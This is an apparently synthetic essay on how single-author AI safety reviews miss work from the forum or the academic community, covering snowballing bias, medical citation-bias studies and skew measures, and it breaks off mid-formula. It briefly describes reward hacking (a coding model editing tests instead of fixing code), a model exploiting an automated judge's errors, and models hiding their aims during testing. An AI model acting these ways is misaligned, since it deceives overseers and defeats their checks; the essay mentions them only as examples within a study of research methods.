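# Community blind spots in single-author AI safety reviews

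## Who reviews AI safety research, and what counts as a blind spot

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether the cause is an attacker, a malfunction or a system pursuing goals its designers did not intend. The work appears in conference papers, journals, company reports and long forum posts, and there is far too much for one person to read. Most people therefore learn about the field through a review, in which someone groups the existing work and judges which parts matter.

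University researchers write some of these reviews, and people who post on the forums write others, often alone. A pseudonymous author called Larks published annual surveys there for donors. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 forum survey, lists earlier overviews, starting with one by Neel Nanda and one by Evan Hubinger, each the sole author. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that reviews are increasingly popular in the literature on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values.

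A reviewer who works alone starts from what they have already read, which in AI safety depends a good deal on where they learned the subject. Someone who learned it through online forums may never have read a machine learning conference paper, while a machine learning professor may never have read a forum post in full. Either can write a careful survey that omits a large body of relevant work without noticing, especially if the colleagues who comment on the draft have read the same things.

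### Narrative and systematic reviews

A narrative review is a survey whose author chooses works by judgement, without a stated search and selection procedure. A systematic review is a survey whose authors state in advance where they will search, what rules they will use to include works and how they will screen them, so that others can repeat the review. Screening means checking everything the search found against the inclusion rules, usually starting with titles and abstracts and then moving to full texts.

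Medicine has the most developed conventions for reporting how a review found and selected its sources. Under *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, a reporting guideline with a 27-item checklist, a systematic review should specify its inclusion and exclusion criteria and every database, website, organisation and reference list searched. Narrative reviews are still common in medicine, though. *A survey of prevalence of narrative and systematic reviews* (Faggion, Bakas and Wasiak, 2017) classified 275 reviews from five leading general medical journals. Only 75 (27%) were described as systematic by their authors. Another 74 reported no method. The remaining 126 described a search but not how studies were selected from the results, so these were narrative reviews too.

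An outsider can audit a systematic review by rerunning the search, applying the inclusion rules and checking whether the same works are selected. A narrative review has no such procedure to rerun, and Faggion and colleagues conclude that it should not be the basis for treating disease. That rule is reasonable for clinical questions but would be harsh for a young field where authors still disagree about what the problems are. The paper that introduced *SANRA*, a scale for grading narrative reviews in medicine, argues that systematic reviews answer specific questions better, but that good narrative reviews will probably keep an important role and should.

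A single author has no second screener, whichever kind of review they write. For their own study, Faggion and colleagues had two people select the reviews independently and discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. Such disagreements show that a selection rule is vague or that someone misread an abstract, and an author working alone lacks this check.

The single author also lacks a second person's reading history, which harms the review before screening begins. Papers can only be screened if the search finds them, and that depends on the venues, keywords and names the author knows to look for. Adding a colleague does not necessarily fix both problems, since someone from the same research group may well catch a misapplied rule but know the same papers.

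### The two literatures

Academic ML safety work is safety-relevant machine learning research published at conferences, in journals or as preprints, mostly by people who do not write on the forums. The largest conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Preprints go on arXiv, a public server that does not require peer review. In peer review, a few specialists, usually anonymous, read a submission and recommend whether to accept it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) lists other practices that mainstream machine learning researchers use to judge work: shared public benchmarks, reproducibility checklists, and the release of code and data. Much of this literature describes methods tested on existing systems, such as training models on human feedback, hardening classifiers against attack, tracing what happens inside a network, or keeping a learning robot from making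 dangerous moves while it explores.

A conference can accept a paper without anyone having repeated its result. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and had only one coder, so the evidence is weak, but it is a useful caution against assuming that peer-reviewed results have been independently checked.

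Forum literature means research posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, most of which have not been through journal or conference peer review. LessWrong is a site where people have long discussed human reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018 and still runs, covers only AI alignment. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.

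Readers of all three sites judge work by voting and commenting. According to the EA Forum's user guide, people may post anything from quick ideas to polished research, and newer posts and those with more votes (or "karma") rank higher on the front page. The Alignment Forum also limits who can post directly. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of a 2021 FAQ on the forum, describes 50 to 100 members who can post without review and can promote other people's posts from LessWrong. It presents "distributed rating of quality" as a form of peer review better suited to the present than journals or conferences.

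Forum users disagree about how well this works. *Publish or perish* urges forum writers to make their work legible to academics. In the comments, one reader who had moved from neuroscience called the forum far superior to a journal, mainly because journal review is so slow. Another commenter thought forum writers could easily mistake their work for progress when reviewers would quickly reject it as a duplicate of papers the writers had never heard of.

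The two literatures also differ in content. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,138 Alignment Forum posts with 707 arXiv papers, using an algorithm to group them by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Theoretical work on the foundations of agency, human values and governance tended to appear on the forum, while applied work on agents trained by reinforcement learning and on tools such as language models tended to appear on arXiv. Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, partly because the site did not let all users list several authors until 2019. The counts are now four years old, and academic safety research in particular has grown a great deal since.

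Many researchers publish on both arXiv and the AI Alignment Forum. The forum drew its members from DeepMind, OpenAI and an academic centre at Berkeley as well as from independent institutes. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was among the five most prolific authors in two of the groups that Kirchner and colleagues found, one leaning towards arXiv and the other towards the forum. This overlap makes a reference list hard to interpret, because a reviewer who cites twenty NeurIPS papers may still have read only one community's work if forum regulars wrote them all.

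### Why a work can be missing

Suppose a reader notices that a review cites nothing from some branch of the field. The reference list alone will not tell them why.

A review may omit work because its author set a limit and said so. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* excluded 13 papers that were not available in English. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) surveyed mainly peer-reviewed work and named LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as outside its scope. The work is still missing from these reviews, but readers know it exists and can look for it elsewhere.

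A reviewer may also leave out work they know because they think it is weak. Forum users have sometimes been open about such judgements. In the discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, one commenter credited safety researchers in effective altruism with something like 70% of the field's work, weighted by value, and doubted that most academic supervisors had much useful to say about long-term alignment. This judgement may be unfair, but because it is public, others can ask how the commenter weighed value or respond with a good paper from a university.

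Another kind of blind spot is an omission that nobody noticed. Kirchner and colleagues provide an unusually clear case because they caught one in their own data. They had built their arXiv collection by manually extending a list that someone else made in 2020. When they plotted papers by year, the arXiv count fell sharply after 2019 while the forum count kept rising, and they suspected that they had missed recent papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers they had from other AI papers that those papers cited, then ran it on the AI section of arXiv. This added 4,621 papers to the original 707, and the decline disappeared. The number of arXiv papers had been growing as fast as the number of forum posts. Some of the additions are surely false positives. The classifier was also trained on the original 707 alignment papers, so it could easily have missed a branch of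 alignment research that they didn't include.

A blind spot is relevant work that a review omits even though its stated scope doesn't exclude it. Work that the author names and explains why they think is weak doesn't count as omitted. But if the author leaves work out because they think it is weak and doesn't say so, it counts as a blind spot even if they could have explained the omission, because readers can't tell that they considered it.

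A hypothetical review of "AGI safety" that cites no papers on adversarial robustness shows how much the author has to write down. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when somebody alters its input to mislead it, for instance by changing a few pixels in a photograph or wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its safety training.

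Leaving out robustness counts as a scope limit only if the author writes something like "I cover the ways in which future systems might come to pursue unintended goals, and I leave out attacks on current models." The title doesn't set that limit, because people disagree about whether robustness belongs to AGI safety. Navaie, for one, cites early work on adversarial examples alongside work on models that hide their aims during testing to show why some failures are hard to foresee. Robustness also bears directly on AGI safety because a model that learns from an automated judge's scores can come to exploit the judge's mistakes, much as an outside attacker would. The author would also have to apply the limit consistently. If the review has a chapter on interpreting today's image classifiers, the author can't have left robustness out because it concerns current models.

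Dismissing a research area counts as a quality judgement only if the review's author names at least some of the papers and gives a reason. For adversarial robustness, the author might argue that attackers keep breaking published defences, or that small changes to pixels reveal little about a system that makes plans. A specialist could check either claim against the literature, but not a remark that the area "seems unpromising". Such a remark also doesn't show that the author has read any of the papers.

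If the author wrote neither, and the work is relevant, the review has a blind spot. A reader can confirm that the review omits these papers, but only the author's admission that they did not know or think of them would prove the omission was unnoticed. Relevance is also open to argument. The author may reply, perhaps correctly, that robustness never belonged in a review of AGI safety, but that would not help readers who had already relied on the review as a guide to the field.

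### Who relies on a single review

Newcomers are the most exposed to a review's blind spots because they have nothing to compare it with. The AI Alignment Forum recommended four introductory series to beginners and then suggested that they start writing up their own thoughts on LessWrong. A reader who found the page in late 2021 later commented that they had taken the list literally, started with the first item, found it confusing, and not known of anything else important to read. This is one person's account, as the commenter said, but it shows a plausible way for a beginner to mistake one community's selection for the whole field.

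Funders use reviews to decide what is neglected, so if a review omits a busy area, a funder may pay for work that others have already done. The forum survey *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* opens by saying that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing the current one, and it concedes that even a list of links is "plenty subjective". In *A descriptive not prescriptive overview*, the forum version of their paper, Kirchner and colleagues suggest comparing their machine-made grouping with overviews by individual researchers. They say the discrepancies could point funding agencies to neglected areas and help governance researchers find natural categories for regulation.

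Policymakers have even less time. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the medical reporting guideline, calls systematic reviews essential for decision makers who would otherwise face an overwhelming volume of research. An official who has read only an academic survey could be well informed about robustness tests but hardly aware of the theoretical case that a model might deceive its testers, and one who has read only a forum survey could have the opposite gap.

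Few studies have measured this bias in AI safety reviews. The closest is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, in which Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined authors from the same camp. Their camps, though, were AI safety and AI ethics, the study of present harms such as unfair treatment by algorithms. They left out preprints and forum posts, and they counted co-authorships because they considered citations too noisy. Kirchner and colleagues compared forum and arXiv, but not what reviewers cite from each. Medicine has better evidence on how reviewers select and miss works, but it must be applied to AI safety with care, because medical reviewers can search large shared databases of indexed studies, and no such database covers forum posts.

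## How one author's reading becomes a reference list

Reviewers can unknowingly favour their own community when they recall what they have read, follow references from those works, decide what belongs to the field, and choose what to discuss at length. Reward hacking is a convenient example because forum writers and machine learning researchers both study it. An AI system hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. A coding model might do this by editing the tests instead of fixing the program.

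### From memory to the finished page

Before rejecting any sources, a forum writer surveying reward hacking will probably first recall the posts that people argued about in the comments, and a machine learning professor will recall conference papers. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call availability bias. Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, cites experimental evidence that this habit affects which studies narrative reviewers select.

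Starting from memory is normal even in carefully planned reviews. *Protocol - realist and meta-narrative evidence synthesis* describes a planned study of how health researchers conduct certain kinds of review. The team would begin by collecting important works that they and other experts already knew, partly by asking through professional networks and email lists. For *The Role of AI in Serious Games and Gamification for Health*, the reviewers asked colleagues as a last step, after their formal search, following the health researchers Greenhalgh and Peacock, who had warned that formal searches can miss important evidence on complex subjects. Asking colleagues is sensible if some of them read the other literature.

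Once the reviewer has some works to start from, called the seed set, they look through the reference lists for more. This method, called snowballing, needs no search terms, which helps when writers use different names for the same thing. *Automatic Evidence Retrieval for Systematic Reviews* describes it as relying on the accumulated searches of many earlier authors. The reviewer therefore inherits the gaps in those searches. If forum posts mostly cite other forum posts, a forum writer can follow references for weeks without getting far into the conference literature.

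The earlier authors may not have searched much either. Leng mentions an estimate that authors have read only about 20% of the works in their bibliographies. If that is even roughly right, authors copy many references from other people's reference lists, so ten papers that cite the same work are not ten independent judgements that it matters.

The author then decides which of the works they found are about reward hacking. This requires a definition, which they will probably base on the works they know best. A forum writer might define the subject as a problem with systems that plan ahead, which leaves out simple game-playing agents that exploit a bug in the scoring. A professor might define it as a measurable gap between the score and the intended result, which leaves out arguments about systems that nobody has built. Both definitions are defensible, but each fits the literature its author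 started with.

Vocabulary causes similar trouble. Before searching the literature for *Clinical and operational insights from data-driven care pathway mapping*, a review of how hospitals use data to trace patients' treatment, the reviewers compared papers they already knew with an earlier review of the subject and found that the terms varied. They suspected that medical and computing journals were reporting similar research, with medical journals stressing clinical use and computing journals stressing method. Their attempts to write search terms that covered everything only partly succeeded, so they changed their approach to avoid accidentally restricting the search to one discipline. An AI safety reviewer who searches only for "reward hacking" could miss papers on "reward misspecification" and posts on "Goodhart's law", the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim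 at it.

Finally, the author decides how much space to give each work. They can easily write a paragraph about a paper from their own community because they know who it was replying to, whether it changed people's minds, and which of its ideas mattered later. They don't know what a paper from the other community changed, so it looks to them like one more experiment, or one more long argument without an experiment, and gets half a sentence. They may describe every work accurately and still give readers the impression that one side did most of the thinking.

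Modest preferences at these later steps compound. Suppose the author has gathered equal numbers of works from both communities. A work from the author's own community has a 90% chance of fitting the definition and then a 90% chance of getting a paragraph, while a work from the other community has a 70% chance at each step. About 62% of the works with a paragraph will then come from the author's community. In practice the author is unlikely to start from an even pool, because snowballing from one community's works tends to stay within that community.

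### How quickly snowballing leaves a community

A simple model shows how slowly this tendency wears off. It has two communities of equal size, A and B, and each work gives a share *h* of its citations to its own community. The *h* is for homophily, the tendency of links to join members of the same group. A reviewer starts with seeds that all come from A, looks up everything they cite, then everything those works cite, and so on.

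At step 1, the expected share of A's works is simply *h*. At step 2, the reviewer can arrive at a work from A in two ways: through another work from A, or through a work from B that cites back across the divide. With *h* at 0.9, the first route contributes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes 82%. In general, if *p*ₖ is A's expected share at step *k*, then

*p*ₖ₊₁ = *h* *p*ₖ + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*ₖ), with *p*₀ = 1,

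and the solution is

*p*ₖ = 1/2 + (2*h* − 1)ᵏ/2.

Each step multiplies A's lead over an even split by 2*h* − 1. When *h* is 0.9, the factor is 0.8, so A's share is 90% at step 1, 82% at step 2 and about 76% at step 3. A's share takes eleven steps to come within five percentage points of an even split. Nobody snowballs that far, because if each work has 20 relevant references, ten seeds lead to 200 references at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 80,000 at the third, counting duplicates.

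The result depends heavily on *h*. If each community gives 70% of its citations to its own side, A's share falls to 58% at the second step and 53% at the third, so a reviewer who followed citations that far would end up with a fairly balanced set. If the figure is 95%, A still has about 86% at the third step. The result also depends on the seeds. If they had been split evenly between A and B, A's expected share would stay at one half at every step for any *h*.

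The model assumes that both communities have the same *h*, that every work has the same number of references, that all of those references lie within the two communities, and that the reviewer follows every one. It counts citations, so a work that five others cite counts five times. It also treats all works within a community as alike, although a few authors who publish in both communities could lead a reviewer across quickly. Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. A reviewer who finds B's works unfamiliar may not follow their references, which would keep the search closer to A than the formula predicts. References also point backwards in time, so each step reaches older work, including work from before one of the communities had written much.

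The value of 0.9 is only an illustration. Roytburg and Miller's figure cannot replace it because it measures co-authorship, and the model's input is a share of citations.

Most reviewers stop snowballing when the references start to look familiar. But the repeats come mainly from the community where the reviewer started, so they don't show that little remains to be found in others. Suppose communities A and B have 200 relevant works each, and every work cites 18 from its own side and 2 from the other, chosen at random. A reviewer who goes through the reference lists of 20 works from A will find, on average, about 170 of A's works and 36 of B's. In the next paper from A, about 16 of the 20 references will already be on their list. The reviewer could easily conclude that they had covered the field while still missing more than four-fifths of B's works.

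In this example, the reviewer could find nearly all the remaining works by reading the reference lists of the 36 works from B. This is harder in real literatures, where a few famous works attract many of the citations. Repeats therefore begin even sooner, and the works from B that the reviewer finds are likely to be the few that everyone in A already knows.

Reviewers also commonly stop when the publications they find become less relevant to the seeds, which has the same weakness. *The Definitions of Health Apps and Medical Apps*, an overview spanning public health and law, stopped after the second level for this reason, although its reviewers had chosen snowballing partly because it can link fields that use different search terms. Every reviewer has to stop somewhere, but a work far from the seeds can still bear directly on the question, especially if it comes from another discipline. *Nature-based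 solutions in spatial planning and policies for climate change adaptation* acknowledges that snowballing may miss articles when the initial set is not comprehensive. Its reviewers tried to reduce this risk by starting from 51 articles they had already gathered in a separate search.

### Reference lists in systematic reviews

Systematic reviewers follow reference lists too, usually after searching a database. Vassar, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Citation bias in otolaryngology systematic reviews*, checked how often this happens in ear, nose and throat medicine. Two people independently recorded the search methods used in 539 systematic reviews from 2008 to 2017. In 390 of the reviews (72%), the reviewers had searched reference lists by hand. Of those 390 reviews, 228 used no other method, such as checking a clinical trial register, to supplement the database search.

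Vassar and colleagues worry that finding articles through reference lists skews reviews towards treatments that appear to work, because authors cite successful trials more often than unsuccessful ones. They could not measure the size of the effect because none of the 539 reviews identified which articles came from reference lists. They recommend that reviewers disclose which articles these were and recalculate their results without them. An AI safety reviewer who kept the same record could see how much of their list came from following one community's citations.

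Giving up on reference lists would still be a mistake. Vassar and colleagues themselves describe an earlier audit of a review on a complex subject, in which two weeks of database searching turned up 35% of the included articles and reference lists turned up 41%. Gøtzsche, in *Citation bias* (2021), gives an example of what reviewers can miss without them. A Dutch team said that their systematic review of studies on citation bias took account of all available evidence, but it omitted a 1987 paper of his. He found the paper by running one of the team's own search terms through PubMed, a medical database. Three of the studies that the team did include had also cited it, so a careful look through their reference lists would have caught the mistake in the database search. Gøtzsche has an obvious interest in whether people cite his papers, but anyone can repeat his check.

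A narrative reviewer may follow reference lists without also searching a database. Their whole collection can then consist of the works they started with and those they found by snowballing, and any skew in it passes directly into the review.

### Reviewers who cite their own discipline and country

The best direct evidence that reviewers favour the literature of their own group comes from reviews of research on chronic fatigue syndrome, an illness of lasting exhaustion. Researchers argued for years about how far its causes were physical or psychological. In *Reviewing the reviews*, Joyce, Rabe-Hesketh and Wessely (1998) examined whether reviewers' backgrounds affected what they cited. They searched four databases for English-language reviews from 1980 to March 1996 and ended up with 89. They recorded each first author's specialty and country, then sorted the references by specialty (six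 categories) and by the journal's country (eight categories).

They also discarded reviews that dealt explicitly with one specialty's view of the illness. An immunologist writing about the immunology of chronic fatigue ought to cite mostly immunology. The remaining reviews covered the syndrome more generally, so readers could reasonably expect them to draw on the same range of work.

Only 3 of the 89 reviews described how the author had searched for literature. Authors from laboratory disciplines preferentially cited laboratory research, and those from psychiatric disciplines preferentially cited psychiatry. Citations also differed by nationality, with US authors taking 71.6% of their references from US journals and UK authors taking 54.9% of theirs from UK journals.

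The 71.6% figure for US authors shows little by itself, because many medical journals are American and an unbiased reviewer might cite many of them. Joyce and colleagues do not give the share of relevant articles that appeared in US journals, so we cannot tell from their figures how far US authors exceeded it. Comparing the two countries partly solves this problem. If UK authors took 54.9% of their references from UK journals, at most 45.1% can have come from US journals, which is at least 26.5 percentage points below the US authors' figure. Both groups were reviewing the same illness, so they cannot both have matched the share of relevant articles in US journals.

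The comparison doesn't show which group was further off. The difference could also be innocent, because a US author writing for US doctors might have good reason to emphasise studies of US patients. The discipline result is harder to excuse, because a patient's illness doesn't depend on the reviewer's specialty.

Joyce and colleagues were themselves involved in the dispute. Wessely's *Papers (Chronic Fatigue Syndrome)* lists many general articles on the syndrome that he wrote before 1998, including one with Joyce, and he worked in a department of psychological medicine. This doesn't invalidate their counts, but sorting references into specialties by title takes some judgement, so the result would be more reassuring if someone from a laboratory discipline also reached it.

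### Reviewers who cite results they agree with

Reviewers may also choose works because of what the works found. House dust mites can trigger asthma, and doctors have often recommended getting rid of them by washing bedding, vacuuming or covering mattresses. *Of mites and men* (Schmidt and Gøtzsche, 2005) found that 63 of the 70 narrative reviews that gave an opinion on anti-mite measures recommended physical ones like these. A systematic review of 28 randomised trials by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research using standard methods, had found no effect.

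Schmidt and Gøtzsche compared the narrative reviews against those 28 trials. For each review, they took the trials that had been available at least two years before it appeared and calculated what share had reported a significant benefit. They then calculated the same share for the trials the reviewer had cited. In their example, three of eight available trials favour a treatment, and a reviewer cites four trials, including all three favourable ones. As a result, 75% of the cited trials are favourable, compared with 37.5% of the available trials.

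Of the 38 reviews that recommended physical measures and could be tested this way, 27 overrepresented favourable trials, 10 were neutral and 1 underrepresented them. If the two kinds of imbalance were equally likely, a split as lopsided as 27 to 1 would occur by chance less than once in a million times. The four reviews that did not recommend physical measures all underrepresented favourable trials, so reviewers on both sides had favoured evidence that supported their conclusions.

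Gøtzsche had co-written the Cochrane review, so he was measuring other reviewers against trials he had helped to select. But the test does not depend on his conclusion that the measures fail, because he and Schmidt recorded a trial as favourable if its authors had reported a significant benefit, even where the two of them doubted the statistics.

Some of the asthma reviewers had found the contrary evidence and set it aside. Of 12 reviews that appeared at least two years after the Cochrane review, 6 cited it, but only one of those 6 declined to recommend physical measures because of it. One reviewer objected that few of the trials had lowered allergen levels, although the Cochrane review had reported similar results for the trials that did. The randomised trial that reviewers cited most often had only seven patients per group, yet it appeared in 22 of the 35 reviews that could have included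 it.

Reviewers can be just as selective when there is very little to read. Leng studied reviews of whether people who have had a heart attack benefit from eating less fat or a different kind of fat. Journals had published only four suitable randomised trials on this question, all between 1965 and 1968. Only the investigators in one trial, in Oslo, concluded that diet helped. Leng found 62 narrative reviews from 1969 to 1984 that cited at least one of the four trials, and classified each by whether it presented the trial evidence as supporting a change of diet.

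Of the 28 supportive reviews, 23 cited only the Oslo trial. To compare how fully each group used the evidence, Leng divided the group's number of citations by the number it would have had if every review in it had cited all four trials. He calls this ratio the density.

| Reviewer's reading of the trials | Reviews | Actual citations | Possible citations | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports changing diet | 28 | 37 | 112 | 0.33 |
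| Neutral | 17 | 46 | 68 | 0.68 |
| Does not support it | 17 | 38 | 68 | 0.56 |

Reviewers who reached no firm conclusion had used the most evidence. Only nine of the 62 reviews cited all four trials. The trials were probably neglected even more than this suggests, because the sample excluded reviews on diet and heart disease that cited none of them.

The four omitted papers appeared in major journals, so the volume of literature hardly explains why reviewers left them out. But the omissions were not necessarily deliberate. Leng considers two possibilities. Reviewers may have found their evidence in other people's papers and copied an existing selection, which would lead a chain of authors to the same trial. Or they may have formed an opinion first and chosen the evidence afterwards. Citation counts cannot show which happened, and both could have.

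### Loyalty to a group or to a conclusion

A reviewer's colleagues often agree with them, so it can be hard to tell whether the reviewer is favouring the colleagues or the conclusion. Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two in *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*. They took 36 articles on whether swimming in chlorinated pools gives children asthma and counted 570 cases in which one article could have cited an earlier one. The later article did so in 191 of them.

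The citation appeared 64% of the time when the two articles shared an author and 28% of the time when they did not. After adjusting for the type of article, Duyx and colleagues estimated that sharing an author made the odds of a citation about five times higher. Articles concluding that swimming was linked to asthma also received more citations, but their odds were only 1.8 times higher, and that result depended on which statistical test the researchers used.

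The dispute over whether swimming is linked to asthma had two main research groups, which never published together. Eleven of the twelve articles from one group supported the link, and none of the nine from the other did. Authors who cited their own group were therefore nearly always citing results that matched their own conclusions. If authors had mainly chosen articles because they agreed with them, articles with the same conclusion should have cited each other more often in general. Duyx and colleagues found little sign of this, so loyalty to one's own group looks like the better explanation in this case.

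This evidence is limited because the sample was only 36 articles, and fewer than half of them were reviews or commentaries. Sharing an author is also a much closer tie than belonging to the same community, which may be all that connects a forum writer to the stranger whose post they cite. Duyx and colleagues suggest that the literature's small size may have helped authors see all of it, without relying on people they knew or references they happened to find. That may be so, but the diet reviewers had an even smaller literature to read and still missed most of it.

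The preference for citing positive results is better established outside the swimming dispute. Gøtzsche summarises an analysis of 52 studies from across the sciences, in which articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without. But he also describes a study of reviews on pneumococcal vaccines, in which trials that did not support the vaccine were twice as likely to be cited as trials that did. All seven adult trials from before 1980 supported the vaccine, while six of the seven later ones did not, so the reviewers may have been favouring recent trials rather than negative ones. Similarly, AI safety reviewers who prefer recent work could seem biased towards one community only because it is publishing more than the other at the time.

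### Applying the medical evidence to AI safety

The chronic fatigue study is the closest parallel to AI safety reviews because it compared what people from separate disciplines cited when they wrote about the same disputed subject. It gives good reason to expect that forum writers and academics will each favour their own literature, at least when they do not search systematically, but it does not show how large the effect will be. Many of the reviewers it studied worked before journals were online and probably relied on what their library held, which would have favoured journals from their own country. Forum posts and preprints are free to read, so if AI safety reviewers show a similar preference, habit and vocabulary are more likely causes than access.

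The snowballing model's warning applies here, but its percentages do not, because it requires a value of *h* for citations between forum and academic work, and that value may differ between the two sides. Forum posts also complicate the procedure because many link to their sources in the text instead of listing them at the end, and software that reads reference lists may miss those links. A reviewer looking for later works that cite a paper could therefore miss every forum post that discusses it.

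The studies of agreeable results are harder to apply to AI safety reviews because they relied on a known set of trials, each of which had either reported a benefit or not. Much forum literature consists of arguments with no measured outcome, and there is no agreed list of the works that a survey of reward hacking should include. The same test would still be possible for narrower questions. If a reviewer recommends a training method for preventing reward hacking, someone could collect the published experiments on it and check whether the reviewer had cited mainly the successful ones.

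On broader questions, community and opinion are likely to be correlated, as they were in the swimming dispute. A forum writer who leaves out an academic paper dismissing the danger of deceptive AI may not know the paper, or may dislike its conclusion. Works whose conclusions are unusual for their community make it easier to tell which. If the review includes sceptical forum posts but misses academic papers that share the author's worries, the author has probably stayed within the literature they know, and a wider search should help. If it includes those papers but omits the sceptical posts, the author is probably selecting by conclusion. A wider search would then help less. Several of the asthma reviewers, for example, had already found the Cochrane review and recommended the measures anyway.

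## How to measure whether a review favours its author's community

The simplest check for community bias is to count a review's references by community. If 80 of 100 references are forum posts, that alone is not evidence of bias, because forum writers may have produced 80% of the relevant work. Showing that the review is skewed requires comparing the community's share of the references with its share of the relevant literature.

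### Three measures of skew

Let *s* be the share of a review's references that come from its author's community, and let *p* be that community's baseline share. The author over-cites the community when *s* is greater than *p*. A critic can express the size of the difference in three ways.

The ratio *s*/*p* is the easiest to explain, but its maximum depends on the baseline, *p*. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, a reviewer whose community wrote 70% of the literature can score at most 1.43, while one whose community wrote 10% can reach 10. Ratios for reviews with different baselines are therefore hard to compare.

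The odds ratio divides the odds of *s* by the odds of *p*:

odds ratio = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] ÷ [*p*/(1 − *p*)].

One measure of whether a review favours its author's community is how many times as likely the reviewer was to cite a given work from that community as one from outside it.

The homophily index is (*s* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *s* is the share of references from the reviewer's own community and *p* is the baseline, that community's share of the whole field. The index is 0 when the references match the baseline and 1 when the reviewer cites only their own community. If a reviewer reserves a fraction *i* of the references for their own community and picks the rest at random from the whole field, then *s* = *i* + (1 − *i*)*p*, and solving for *i* gives the index.

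In an invented example, a forum writer publishes a review with 100 references, 80 of them forum posts, so *s* is 0.8. The field has 1,000 relevant works, half of them from the forum. The writer has cited 80 of 500 forum works (16%) and 20 of 500 academic works (4%), which gives an odds ratio of 4. The index is 0.6. A reviewer who reserved 60 references for forum posts and picked the other 40 at random would, on average, get the same split between forum and academic works.

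If forum writers had instead produced 700 of the 1,000 works, the same review would appear to favour them much less. It would have cited 11.4% of the forum works and 6.7% of the academic ones, giving an odds ratio of 1.7 and an index of 0.33.

| Forum's baseline share | Ratio | Odds ratio | Homophily index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.60 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
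| 90% | 0.89 | 0.4 | −1.00 |

Every row describes the same review, but the verdicts range from strong favouritism to neglect of the writer's own community. The index has no fixed lower limit, as the last row shows, so the odds ratio is the better choice when a reviewer may have under-cited their own side.

Chance can noticeably change the share of forum works in a short reference list. Suppose a review has 50 references and 40 come from the forum. If the forum wrote half the literature, a reviewer choosing at random would cite at least 40 forum works about once in 80,000 times. If the forum wrote 70%, it would happen about 8% of the time, so the count would be weak evidence of favouritism. Chance matters more than these figures suggest because references come in clusters: a writer who cites one post in a series often cites the next.

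### Where the baseline comes from

A critic could take the baseline from an academic index. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications up to 2019 in the scholarly databases Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. This check limits irrelevant results, but it cannot show how many relevant papers the search missed. Nearly everything they found was a conference paper, journal article, review or book, and they warn that a considerable amount of interesting research appears only in preprints, blogs and blog comments.

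With a baseline from such an index, the forum's share would be close to zero. A survey would then seem balanced if it cited no forum posts and biased towards the forum if it cited even a handful.

The index also contains many papers that few forum writers would count as AI safety. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications* (249), and common keywords included fuzzy systems (929 papers) and genetic algorithms (738). Juric and colleagues counted explainability and interpretability as part of safety, which probably explains much of this. Someone who thinks AI safety is about controlling highly capable future systems would discard most of these papers, which would sharply increase the forum's share.

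A forum archive has the opposite fault, because it contains an academic paper only if somebody posted it there. A combined collection is better, but its builders still have to decide how thoroughly to search each source. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), as Kirchner and colleagues first titled their comparison of forum and arXiv texts, is an early attempt. Its baseline depended heavily on the arXiv search. The forum's share fell from 75% to 29% when their classifier added the arXiv papers they had missed, and would be 41% if half of those additions were false positives.

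If 60% of the references in a forum writer's review are forum posts, the review's odds ratio is 0.5 against the 75% baseline, so the writer seems to have neglected the forum. Against the 29% baseline, the ratio is 3.7, so the writer seems to have favoured it. Both baselines come from the same team and the same set of forum posts.

Counting works also treats them as equal. A forum writer may split one long argument into ten posts, while an academic paper of the same length counts once. Ignoring posts with few votes lowers the forum share, and ignoring preprints raises it. Either choice is defensible if the critic also applies it to the review's references. The baseline should cover the same subject and dates as the review, since nobody can cite work that did not yet exist.

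The comparison can also be circular, because researchers often build their collections from earlier reviews, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they extended somebody else's list. Roytburg and Miller took 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords mainly from surveys of the two fields, then tested them on papers that the same surveys cited. The keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. This test shows how well the keywords recover what earlier reviewers had found. If those reviewers all missed a branch of the field, the baseline could miss it too, and a new review with the same blind spot would appear balanced.

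### Estimating the size of the field from overlapping lists

If nobody has a complete list of the field, comparing two incomplete lists may show how much is missing. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

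Suppose one person lists 400 works on AI safety, another lists 300, and the lists share 20. The second person found 20 of the first person's 400 works, or 5%. If they found 5% of everything, the field has 300/0.05 = 6,000 works. In general,

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

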